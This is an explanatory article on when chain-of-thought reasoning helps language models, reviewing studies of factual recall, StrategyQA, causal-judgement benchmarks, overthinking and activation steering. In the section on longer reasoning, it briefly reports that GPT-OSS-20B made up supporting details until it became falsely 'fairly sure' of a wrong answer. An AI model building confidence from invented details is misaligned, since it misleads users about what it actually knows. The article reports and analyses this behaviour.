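In the second chain, the model never states Kadri's sport, so it has nothing to compare with baseball and its answer is close to a guess. The third chain's logic is valid, but it relies on the false premise that being out at home is part of hockey. More careful reasoning from the same premises would still lead to the wrong answer, "yes".

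A model can start from a false premise and still reach the right answer by luck. One that thought Kadri played soccer would still answer "no". Wei and colleagues warn that this is much more common on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions than on maths problems, so a model can score well on Sports Understanding while relying on many false premises.

### Why more steps can't create a missing fact

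However long a model reasons, it draws on the same trained parameters. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this into a theorem. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, T all the text it writes while reasoning, and R its final answer. Then:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I(A; R), the mutual information between A and R, measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about A. The text T depends on the truth only through what the model learned in training, so neither T nor the final answer drawn from it can contain more information about A than the model does.

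This also limits accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least:

1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

If a model has no information about which of 1,000 possible answers is right, its error rate is at least 90%, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since blind guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. With only two possible answers, the bound falls to zero and is no use, although a model that knows nothing relevant still can't beat a coin toss on average.

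The accuracy bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which the model can't work out from anything else it knows. An athlete's sport isn't completely arbitrary. A model that has never come across João Moutinho might guess from his Portuguese name that he plays soccer, and writing out steps might help it make that inference. The theorem allows this because the model already had the information that supports the guess.

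### Absent, not recalled or misapplied

A model that gets the Kadri question wrong may never have learned one of the facts, may have learned it but failed to recall it, or may have recalled both facts and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test that distinguishes facts a model lacks from facts it has but fails to recall. One of their examples is the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, even though both questions concern the same fact.

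They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact, usually about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. It had to do this without written reasoning, so that it couldn't infer the answer step by step. They counted a fact as stored if, on either task, more than half of the model's gradable answers from eight attempts were correct.

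The recall test removed the passage and used four questions, two in each direction. The model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly. It answered the questions both with and without reasoning.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. By reasoning, the models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, presumably through inference, lucky guesses or stored facts that the test had missed.

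Small models more often lack the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model lacked 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter model lacked 23%. The strongest models fail on obscure facts mainly because they can't recall them directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Reasoning raised that share by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for facts from the most popular pages.

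To detect the third failure, misapplying a fact, you can put the facts in the question and see whether the model still gets it wrong. If only one thing has gone wrong, the results should look like this:

| Failure | Completes the fact in its original passage | Answers a plain question about the fact | Answers the original question when given the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact is absent | No | No | Yes |
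| Fact is stored but not recalled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fact is recalled but misapplied | Yes | Yes | No |

A model can also pass all three tests and still get the original question wrong. That is a recall failure too, but it happens because the model did not identify which fact was relevant.

LaMDA's training data almost certainly included text about baseball, so its statement that being out at home is part of hockey looks more like failed recall than missing knowledge. The written steps alone don't show which one caused the mistake. Researchers can sometimes recover a correct answer from a model's hidden states even when its written answer is wrong, but they would still need further tests to identify the cause.

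### Why the gain on Sports Understanding varies so much

Text-davinci-003 gained 24 points from written steps on Sports Understanding, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 5 each. One likely reason is that text-davinci-003's prompt included three exemplars that name the player's sport, name the sport the action belongs to, and compare the two. Llama and Qwen were given only a general instruction to reason step by step, which didn't specify which facts to look for.

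There is good evidence that the exemplars matter. Wei and colleagues used exemplars from the task, and even PaLM 8B, which is about the size of Llama, rose from 55.1% to 75.2%. They also had three people independently write the chains of thought for LaMDA's exemplars. LaMDA scored 59.5% when it answered directly and between 75.4% and 85.8% with written steps, depending on who wrote the chains.

The facts had to come before the answer to help. LaMDA scored 63.0% when it gave its answer first and wrote out the reasoning afterwards, and 61.6% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning.

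Text-davinci-003 may also contain facts about more athletes, since it is probably a much larger model. After correcting for guessing, the scores with written steps would mean that text-davinci-003 had both facts available for 92% of the questions, Llama for 58% and Qwen for 50%. These accuracies don't show whether the missing facts were absent from the model or not retrieved.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the results of Flan-PaLM, which gained little even with exemplars. It probably contains much the same information about athletes as ordinary PaLM, but at 62 billion parameters it gained only 2 or 3 points, while Wei and colleagues found that PaLM 62B rose from 72.1% to 93.6%. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues used different exemplars and the original BIG-Bench version of the task, but it suggests that having the information doesn't guarantee a large gain either.

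The 24-point and 5-point results come from different models and different prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is due to each. Running text-davinci-003 without exemplars, and Llama and Qwen with them, would separate the two effects. Asking each model which sport each athlete plays would then show how much of the remaining difference comes from knowledge.

### StrategyQA hides which facts are needed

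Sports Understanding always requires the same two kinds of fact. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", is harder because the model also has to work out which facts it needs. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) contrasts that question with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which requires the same facts but makes the comparison of dates explicit.

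The hidden steps can be quite long. To find out whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, for example, you have to work out:

1. what kind of battery a Prius uses
2. what that battery is made of
3. the melting point of that material
4. whether a microwave can get that hot

The first three steps look up facts, and each depends on the one before. The last also involves a comparison.

Crowd workers wrote each question from a Wikipedia term, such as "silk", and an assigned answer of yes or no. They also wrote the facts needed to answer it. In later tasks, workers broke the question into steps and found Wikipedia paragraphs that supported those steps.

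The researchers also filtered out easy questions. They rejected a question if at least four of five trained models answered it correctly, or if all three models in a second set did. They kept retraining the second set on the new questions so that workers couldn't reuse the same pattern. The benchmark has 2,780 questions. People answered 87% correctly, and the best model in the original experiments answered about 66% correctly.

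Wei and colleagues ran both tasks with exemplars, and every model gained more on Sports Understanding:

| Model | Sports: direct | Steps | Gain | StrategyQA: direct | Steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 57.9 | 65.3 | +7.4 | 59.0 | 53.3 | −5.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 59.5 | 85.8 | +26.3 | 62.4 | 65.4 | +3.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 69.6 | 82.4 | +12.8 | 65.9 | 65.4 | −0.5 |
| Codex | 71.7 | 98.5 | +26.8 | 67.1 | 73.2 | +6.1 |
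| PaLM 8B | 55.1 | 75.2 | +20.1 | 55.6 | 53.5 | −2.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 72.1 | 93.6 | +21.5 | 58.4 | 63.4 | +5.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 80.5 | 95.4 | +14.9 | 68.6 | 77.8 | +9.2 |

(UL2 is another Google model. The text of the paper gives PaLM 540B's StrategyQA score with steps as 75.6% instead of 77.8%, which would make the gain 7.0 points.)

The difference probably arises because an exemplar from Sports Understanding shows which facts to look for in every other question in the task. A StrategyQA exemplar about Aristotle's lifetime doesn't help with a question about the melting point of a battery. Without exemplars, Llama gained 11 points on StrategyQA and Qwen gained 5, so the advantage of Sports Understanding disappeared in those models.

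LaMDA was asked in StrategyQA whether a sophist would use an épée. It correctly wrote that a sophist is skilled in persuasion and that an épée is a sword, but wrongly concluded that a sophist could use one. It left out the fact that the original sophists taught in ancient Greece, more than two thousand years before the modern épée.

LaMDA produced the fact it needed but misapplied it when asked whether Harry Potter could book a flight on Asiana Airlines. It correctly stated that he is fictional, but then concluded that he "can do anything".

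### How often premises are missing or false

Wei and colleagues counted missing steps by hand, but only on GSM8K maths problems. One added step would have corrected 11 of 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA and 18 of 45 by PaLM 62B. These steps weren't necessarily facts about the world. In one example, LaMDA worked out that two recipes had 20 and 40 instructions but didn't add the numbers.

The researchers' count may also miss some omitted facts. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces you can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B used the fact that a foot is 12 inches, which the problem doesn't state, and correctly answered 8. The smaller model's chain lacks that fact, but the researchers classified its mistake as a failure to understand the question.

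*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) counts false premises on a much larger scale, using factual questions. The researchers sampled 100 chains of thought from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 2,000 questions. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, and half from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates with the names of people, places and other entities. The researchers then extracted the facts from each chain and had a model with web search check them one by one.

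| Benchmark | Correct answers when all stated facts were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Some of this gap exists because harder questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To control for this, the researchers also compared chains for the same question. Chains with a false fact still reached the correct answer less often, but the difference was much smaller. False facts probably do some harm themselves, although they may also just be a sign that an attempt was already going badly.

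Neither analysis measures how often models omit a necessary fact on tasks like Sports Understanding and StrategyQA. Omissions are harder to count than false statements because a checker has to know what the chain should have included.

### Does reasoning improve factual recall?

Turning reasoning on usually helps. The cleanest experiments use models whose reasoning researchers can switch off, so that stored knowledge stays the same. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, did this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. The table combines their results with those of Gekhman and colleagues:

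| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | +14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | +6.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | +13.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | +4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | +0.6 |
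| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 27.9 | +7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 56.9 | +11.2 |

These gains are real but smaller than the 55 points GPT-OSS-20B gained on a set of competition maths problems. The smallest model barely gained on factual questions, as you'd expect if it hadn't stored most of the answers.

Most of these questions ask for a single fact, so it isn't obvious why reasoning helps. Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for two causes, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it scored 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, most of the improvement it got from real reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. LaMDA gained almost nothing from its row of dots, perhaps because nobody had trained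 it to reason at length.

The other cause is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it the facts from its own reasoning, except any that revealed the answer, and it was right again. Across both benchmarks, reasoning raised the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of many attempts, and supplying such facts without reasoning produced most of that improvement.

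Training can improve recall further. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 71.5% to 74.5% on StrategyQA, which it hadn't trained on. The reasoning didn't look clearly better to a human reader, but the trained model often reached the right answer sooner.

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without search and found that, for most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently with longer reasoning. The reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini became more than eight times longer with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, probably because the lower limit cut their reasoning short, but raising the limit to 2,048 brought no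 further improvement.

Several models also gave more false answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered incorrectly rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the models had instructions to answer only if they were sure, and longer reasoning made some of them attempt more questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined.

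In one case, GPT-OSS-20B first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. It then made up supporting details until it wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. However, two models gave fewer false answers after longer reasoning, mainly because they declined to answer more often.

These results are compatible with the gains from turning reasoning on. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none, but that the benefit of additional reasoning levels off. In the filler experiment, performance on SimpleQA-Verified similarly improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. A model has little to gain from continuing once it has recalled what it can.

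### Checking facts and looking them up

If false premises cause wrong answers, one remedy is to check the premises. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that if Gemini 2.5 Flash used only chains that stated facts, all of them true, its accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Requiring only that the chain state some facts, true or not, would bring more than half of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and about half of the gain on EntityQuestions. The calculation relies on a checker with web search, so it isn't evidence that the model could spot its own false premises.

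*Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) describes a similar method for StrategyQA. It retrieves paragraphs related to each sentence in a chain of thought, then scores the chain by how well the paragraphs support or contradict it. This could detect the false claim that being out at home is part of hockey, but it might well give a high score to LaMDA's chain about the sophist, in which both stated premises are true but the important one is missing.

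Search can also supply a fact that the model never learned, which reasoning alone can't do. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by more than 10 points.

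## Why do written steps add little to judgements of humour, taste and causation?

Written steps add little to judgements of humour, taste and causation mainly because these judgements rarely have intermediate results to work out. The correct answer is what most people chose or would say, and no agreed procedure leads to it. Steps can also make answers worse when a model uses them to apply a rule that people don't follow. But some judgements, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, break down into smaller questions, and steps may help with these judgements.

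### Answers that record opinions

The answers to five of the language tasks depend much more on people's agreement than the answers in Tracking Shuffled Objects, where the swaps determine that Claire ends up with the red ball. Movie Recommendation and Ruin Names depend on what people like or find funny, Snarks and Disambiguation QA on how readers take a sentence, and Causal Judgement on whom or what people would call a cause.

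One Ruin Names question, in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, asks for the humorous edit of "the dark knight rises". Two of the options contain typing errors, "thetdark" and "kniggt". The other two change "dark" to "bark" or "dork", and the stored answer is "dork". A model can easily rule out the typing errors by reasoning in steps, but it still has to choose between two real words, and there is a decent case for "bark". Most people probably find "dork" funnier because it insults a solemn hero, but that explains their preference after the fact and doesn't help a model predict which joke people will prefer.

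People's opinions can still follow a pattern. This is easiest to see in Causal Judgement, because psychologists have varied the stories one detail at a time and recorded how the answers change.

### Two stories about causes

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories about causes from 20 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes (48 stories), "no" if fewer than 40% did (50 stories), and "ambiguous" otherwise (46 stories). BIG-Bench includes an earlier version of the dataset, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) uses stories from the later one, including the two below.

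The first story, from MoCa's *Causal Stories*, is about Suzy and Billy, whose boss tells them both to arrive at exactly 9 am. They do, and set off a motion detector that needs only one person in the room. When asked whether Billy caused it to go off, fifteen people said yes and ten said no, so the label is "ambiguous".

A natural way to reason about this is to ask whether the detector would have gone off anyway, which lawyers call the but-for test. If Billy had stayed at home, Suzy would still have been in the room and the detector would still have gone off, so Billy didn't cause it. That argument is defensible, and ten of the 25 people also answered "no", but both "no" and "yes" count as wrong. To get this question right, a model has to predict that people will disagree.

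In the second story, also from MoCa, a company's central computer deletes some spam emails whenever two people are logged in at once, although nobody knows this. Company policy lets only Alice log in in the mornings and only Zoe in the afternoons. One day Zoe breaks the rule and logs in at 9 am, at the same time as Alice, and the computer deletes the emails. Did Alice cause the deletion?

By the but-for test, Alice caused the loss of the emails, because without her only one person would have been logged in and the emails would still be there. But 19 of the 25 people said she didn't cause it, presumably because she was doing what she was supposed to do.

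The collection has several close variants of these stories. This table compares people's answers with the but-for test and with another simple test, whether the person's action would have been enough by itself:

| Story | Person asked about | But-for test | Enough alone? | People who said yes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector needs one person | Billy | No | Yes | 15 of 25 | Ambiguous |
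| Detector needs two people | Billy | Yes | No | 6 of 25 | No |
| Computer sends an empty email, no policy | Zoe | Yes | No | 7 of 25 | No |
| Computer sends an empty email, Zoe breaks the policy | Zoe | Yes | No | 23 of 25 | Yes |
| Computer deletes spam, Zoe breaks the policy | Alice | Yes | No | 6 of 25 | No |
| Computer deletes customer information, Zoe breaks the policy | Zoe | Yes | No | 16 of 25 | Yes |

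The but-for test matches only two of the six labels. In the detector stories, it predicts the opposite of people's judgements. Far more people called Billy the cause when one person was enough and his presence made no difference than in MoCa's version where the detector needed him. Asking whether the action would have been enough alone matches three labels.

A test based only on whether the person broke a rule, regardless of the mechanism, matches five of the six. In the MoCa story with no policy, 7 of 25 people said that Zoe caused the empty email. When she broke a policy by logging in, 23 of 25 did. The physical events are the same, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with samples this small.

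A written procedure might still work, since Nie and colleagues point out that formal models already reproduce people's choices in stories like these. But a chain of thought would have to use a rule about norms, which isn't an obvious starting point for a question about causes. The rule also doesn't predict how many people will agree. Zoe's share fell from 23 people to 16 in the MoCa story where the computer deleted customer information instead of sending an empty email, even though the same policy was broken in the same way.

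BBH's own questions create the same problem. Hugging Face's copy gives "no" as the answer for the story about the black and red wires, although there would have been no short circuit without the black wire. In another question from the same copy, Louie will win $100 if he makes either a three-point shot or a layup. He makes a three-pointer at the start of the game and a layup at the end. Did he win because of the layup? The stored answer is "no", which agrees with the but-for test, since he would have won without it. A model that carefully applied the test to both questions would get one right and one wrong.

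### How much can a model get right?

Some of these labels were decided by narrow margins. One more "yes" would have changed the label of the detector story. When 60% of a sample of 25 say yes, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. If exactly 60% of the whole population would say yes, a new sample of 25 would produce the label "yes" about 42% of the time and "ambiguous" most of the rest. Even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would therefore lose marks on stories like this.

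BBH's two-way version has no "ambiguous" option, but it is still hard because people disagree about the answers, which may be why the average human rater got only 70% right.

Nie and colleagues found that GPT-4, answering directly, matched people's three-way labels on 43% of the causal stories, and text-davinci-003, also answering directly, matched them on 41%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Always answering "no" would have matched 35%.

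BBEH's causal task includes questions about what people would say caused an event, and questions about whether an event was a necessary or a sufficient cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from the same period as the benchmark, scored 45% on the first kind, where guessing would get 33%, and 71% on the second, where guessing would get 50%. That is about 18% of the way from chance to a perfect score on the first kind, and 42% on the second.

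The but-for argument works well on the second kind of question. Billy's arrival was sufficient but not necessary to set off the detector, and Alice's login was necessary but not sufficient for the deletion. Everyone who accepts the definitions should give these answers, however they feel about blame. The two scores show that a model can be much better at answering a defined causal question than at predicting a causal opinion. They don't measure the gain from written steps, because they compare different questions rather than different prompts.

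### Nothing to calculate, or the wrong rule

The simplest explanation is that these judgements involve no useful steps to write down. In Ruin Names, a sentence about why "dork" is amusing mostly restates an association that the model could already use when it answered directly. If so, the gain should be close to zero, and the average gain across the judgement tasks is close to zero for Llama, Qwen and text-davinci-003.

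It doesn't explain large losses like PaLM 2-L's on Movie Recommendation, though. There, the steps must sometimes have replaced good answers with bad ones.

Written steps may add little when they apply an explicit rule that people don't follow. Llama may have done this when it looked for a shared theme and went from *Rocky* and *Toy Story* to an obscure French fantasy film. People who like such famous films are more likely to want another popular Hollywood film from around the same time. But that is an odd thing to call a similarity, so a chain of thought written to justify a choice may leave it out.

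Nie and colleagues provide some evidence that models recognise the right considerations but give them the wrong weight. Given a few examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 could identify features of a causal story, such as whether an event was abnormal, with 85.5% accuracy. The team then compared average answers to stories with and without each feature to estimate how much it changed the probability of a "yes". An abnormal event made people about 25 percentage points more likely to say yes, and it had an even larger effect on text-davinci-003. That model also put more weight on departures from what usually happens, whereas people put more on breaches of explicit rules.

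The team also read each model's explanations for ten wrong answers. GPT-4 never misstated the facts of a causal story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so twice. Ten answers per model is a small sample, but it suggests that the better models usually got the facts right and reached a different judgement from people. These models weren't writing out steps before they answered, so the steps can't have caused the disagreement. But if a model already weighs the considerations differently from people, writing out its reasoning won't necessarily correct that.

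*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) makes a similar but more general argument that more reasoning helps when a reasoner can tell which of its inferences are reliable. When it can't, each extra inference adds noise, and it does best to commit to whatever the first step or two suggest. Movie Recommendation fits this description fairly well, because the four films in a question have many features in common and the question doesn't indicate which features matter.

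Multiple-choice options may make the problem worse. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models answered questions about what characters in a story believe or intend. They often worked backwards from an option to justify it instead of deducing the answer from the story. Telling them to reach an answer before matching it to an option made them better at rejecting wrong options. Longer reasoning was also associated with more failures. Difficult questions could cause both, but limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length itself probably caused some of them.

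Researchers could test the wrong-rule explanation directly on Causal Judgement. If written steps lead a model to apply the but-for test, its new mistakes should occur mostly in stories where that test gives a different answer from the label. If the steps only add noise, the mistakes should be spread more evenly.

### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

Putting an impression into words may also interfere with it. In a psychology experiment, people who had described a face were worse at picking it out afterwards. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chain of thought makes models worse at six tasks on which deliberation makes people worse.

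Three of the tasks were:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and decides whether a new string fits. People can do this without being able to say how. There were 4,400 problems from 100 grammars.
- **Face recognition.** The model sees a face and picks the same person from five images. All the faces match the same verbal description, so words such as "short brown hair" are no help. There were 500 problems.
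- **Vehicles with exceptions.** The model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, while each vehicle's licence plate identifies it exactly.

The other three involved abilities that models and people have to different degrees. In one, the model judged whether two statements contradict each other. In another, it estimated how much water a cup needs to spill at the same angle as a second cup when tilted. In the last, it chose the best of four apartments based on a long list of features.

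These are the results for the three models that took all six tasks, with the direct score first and the score with written steps second:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Accuracy | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Face recognition | Accuracy | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Vehicles with exceptions | Passes needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
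| Contradictory statements | Accuracy | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
| Tilting cups | Accuracy | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing an apartment | Accuracy | 61 → 63 | 64 → 76 | 55 → 64 |

(The figures for contradictory statements come from the largest of three sets of sentences, and those for apartments are averages over three levels of difficulty.)

Most of the losses in the first three rows are large, and other models had them too. On artificial grammar, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 9. All six models tested on face recognition did worse with written steps, although one model's difference could have been due to chance.

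The paper's most striking result is a 36-point gap on artificial grammar, between 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly and 57.7% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers compared two models because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than from the reasoning. GPT-4o's own 23-point loss with chain-of-thought prompting is more reliable evidence because it involves only one model.

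The effect seen in people mostly didn't carry over to the other three tasks. GPT-4o gained 41 points at spotting contradictions, probably because its training data contained plenty of formal logic, while the people in the original experiment had no training in it. No difference on the cup-tilting task was statistically significant. People seem to solve that problem by imagining the movement, which these models presumably couldn't do under either prompt.

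Choosing an apartment is the closest of the six tasks to a matter of taste, and on the whole written steps helped. (Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with them, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.) The original experiment showed people 48 statements for four seconds each, so those who deliberated had to rely on memory, while the models could see the whole list. More importantly, the researchers defined the best apartment as the one with the highest average rating, using GPT-4o's ratings of how much each feature would matter to an average tenant. A model could therefore do well by estimating the ratings and adding them up. The steps might have helped much less if the correct answer had been the apartment people actually rented.

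The vehicle task fits the wrong-rule explanation better than the idea that words crowd out impressions. With written steps, GPT-4o stayed at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the share that follows the tempting rule. When told to match licence plates, it did as well with steps as without. Similar hints on artificial grammar closed only a small part of the gap, so the problem there may well be that the pattern is hard to put into words.

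Liu and colleagues also checked whether choosing tasks on which people overthink finds failures better than choosing tasks at random. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and written steps, and none had an average loss as large as the one on their own tasks. This is good evidence that their method finds harmful cases, but none of their tasks involved jokes, films or blame, so applying the result to BBH's judgement tasks relies on analogy.

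### Sarcasm and pronouns

Snarks and Disambiguation QA are partial exceptions. Llama and Qwen both gained a little on Snarks, and the Papers With Code 2 leaderboard *Sarcasm Detection on BIG-bench (SNARKS)* lists PaLM 2 at 78.7% with direct answers and 84.8% with written steps. But Snarks has so few questions that none of these gains reaches two standard errors. The largest Flan-PaLM also did worse with steps, so any real benefit is probably small.

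Written steps could plausibly help a model detect sarcasm, though. Given two invented sentences, "Wonderful, the train is on time" and "Wonderful, the train is two hours late", a model can write down what each one praises and then check whether anyone would sincerely praise it. Few people do this consciously, but most would accept the argument, and it correctly identifies the second sentence as sarcastic. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, supports this idea. Extended thinking helped on questions about social intent, where the model has to reconsider a literal reading, but hurt on some other kinds, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer.

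Disambiguation QA suits written steps even better, because each step can give a real intermediate result. To work out who "they" refers to in the sentence about the homeowner and the inspector, a model can replace the pronoun with each person in turn. It makes sense for the homeowner to ask about a house the homeowner had purchased, but much less sense if the inspector had purchased it. If both versions made sense, the answer would be "ambiguous".

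The gain that Mehrafarin and Konstas found for Llama on this task is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's direct answers were barely better than guessing, so it had a lot to gain from trying each reading separately. Text-davinci-003 was already twice as accurate as Llama without steps, and adding them didn't help.

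## When the written steps end in a wrong answer, did the model know the right one?

The model probably knew the right answer in some cases, but the main experiment on BBH can't show how many. Researchers changed one vector inside a model, and it then correctly answered most of the questions it had got wrong both with and without written steps. However, they used the correct answer to find that vector, so on multiple-choice tasks they may have just pushed the model towards the right option. The written steps don't show whether the model knew the right answer either, because they often leave out what decided the answer it gave.

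### Copying a hidden state into another run

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. The list a layer produces for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and you can think of it as an arrow with a length and a direction in 4,096-dimensional space. The last token of the prompt matters most for a direct answer, because the model uses its hidden state at the final layer to predict the next token.

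Activation patching tests what a hidden state contributes by copying it into another run. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas did the following:

1. They had the model write out steps and saved the hidden states of the tokens it wrote.
2. They gave it the same question with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. At one layer, they replaced the state of the last prompt token with a saved state.
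4. They let the model continue and checked its answer.

The model always picked its most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the copied state.

An earlier paper, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), used this method on GSM8K. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. In its chain of thought, Llama calculated 145% of 200 as 0.145 × 200 = 29 and gave a total of 229. The researchers then copied a state from the word "find" in that chain into the direct run. Llama then calculated that 45% of 200 is 90, so there are 290 pears, and correctly answered 490.

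At least one copied state led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Each problem had well over 2,000 combinations of token and layer to try, so these rates are not strong evidence that the models already knew the answers. The George example also looks more like a second attempt than a stored answer. In Llama, copied states that led to a full written solution were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led to just an answer.

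The content of the copied state matters. In a test on 100 problems with Llama, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful states with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% of the patches still worked.

### Building a direction for each question

In their later study, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to all 25 of their tasks. They called a state "recovering" if copying it produced the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

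They then averaged the recovering states from each question's chain to get c⁺, averaged the failed ones to get c⁻, and combined the two:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 × c⁻

Subtracting half the average of the failed states moves the direction d further from those states while keeping it close to the recovering ones. Finally, they rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its length unchanged, and let the model answer.

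In an invented example with two dimensions instead of thousands, c⁺ is (4, 3) and c⁻ is (5, 0), so d is (1.5, 3). A direct-prompt state of (−3, 4) becomes roughly (2.2, 4.5), which has the same length, 5, but points along d.

With these directions, Llama's average accuracy was 85%, compared with 46% for direct answers and 69% for written steps. Qwen's was 86%, compared with 52% and 77%. The rotated runs took 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as a chain. Of the questions each model got wrong under both ordinary prompts, Llama answered 64% correctly with the directions and Qwen answered 70%.

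| Task | Llama, with direction | Change from written steps | Qwen, with direction | Change from written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep Arithmetic | 82 | +16 | 74 | −15 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (7) | 56 | +11 | 62 | −12 |
| Web of Lies | 92 | 0 | 87 | −8 |
| Sports Understanding | 86 | +7 | 92 | +17 |
| Causal Judgement | 83 | +24 | 86 | +31 |
| Movie Recommendation | 86 | +33 | 94 | +34 |
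| Ruin Names | 93 | +31 | 89 | +38 |
| Snarks | 95 | +24 | 93 | +17 |

The directions raised accuracy by 22 to 36 points over direct answering on the tasks where written steps hadn't helped (Movie Recommendation and Ruin Names for both models, and Causal Judgement for Qwen).

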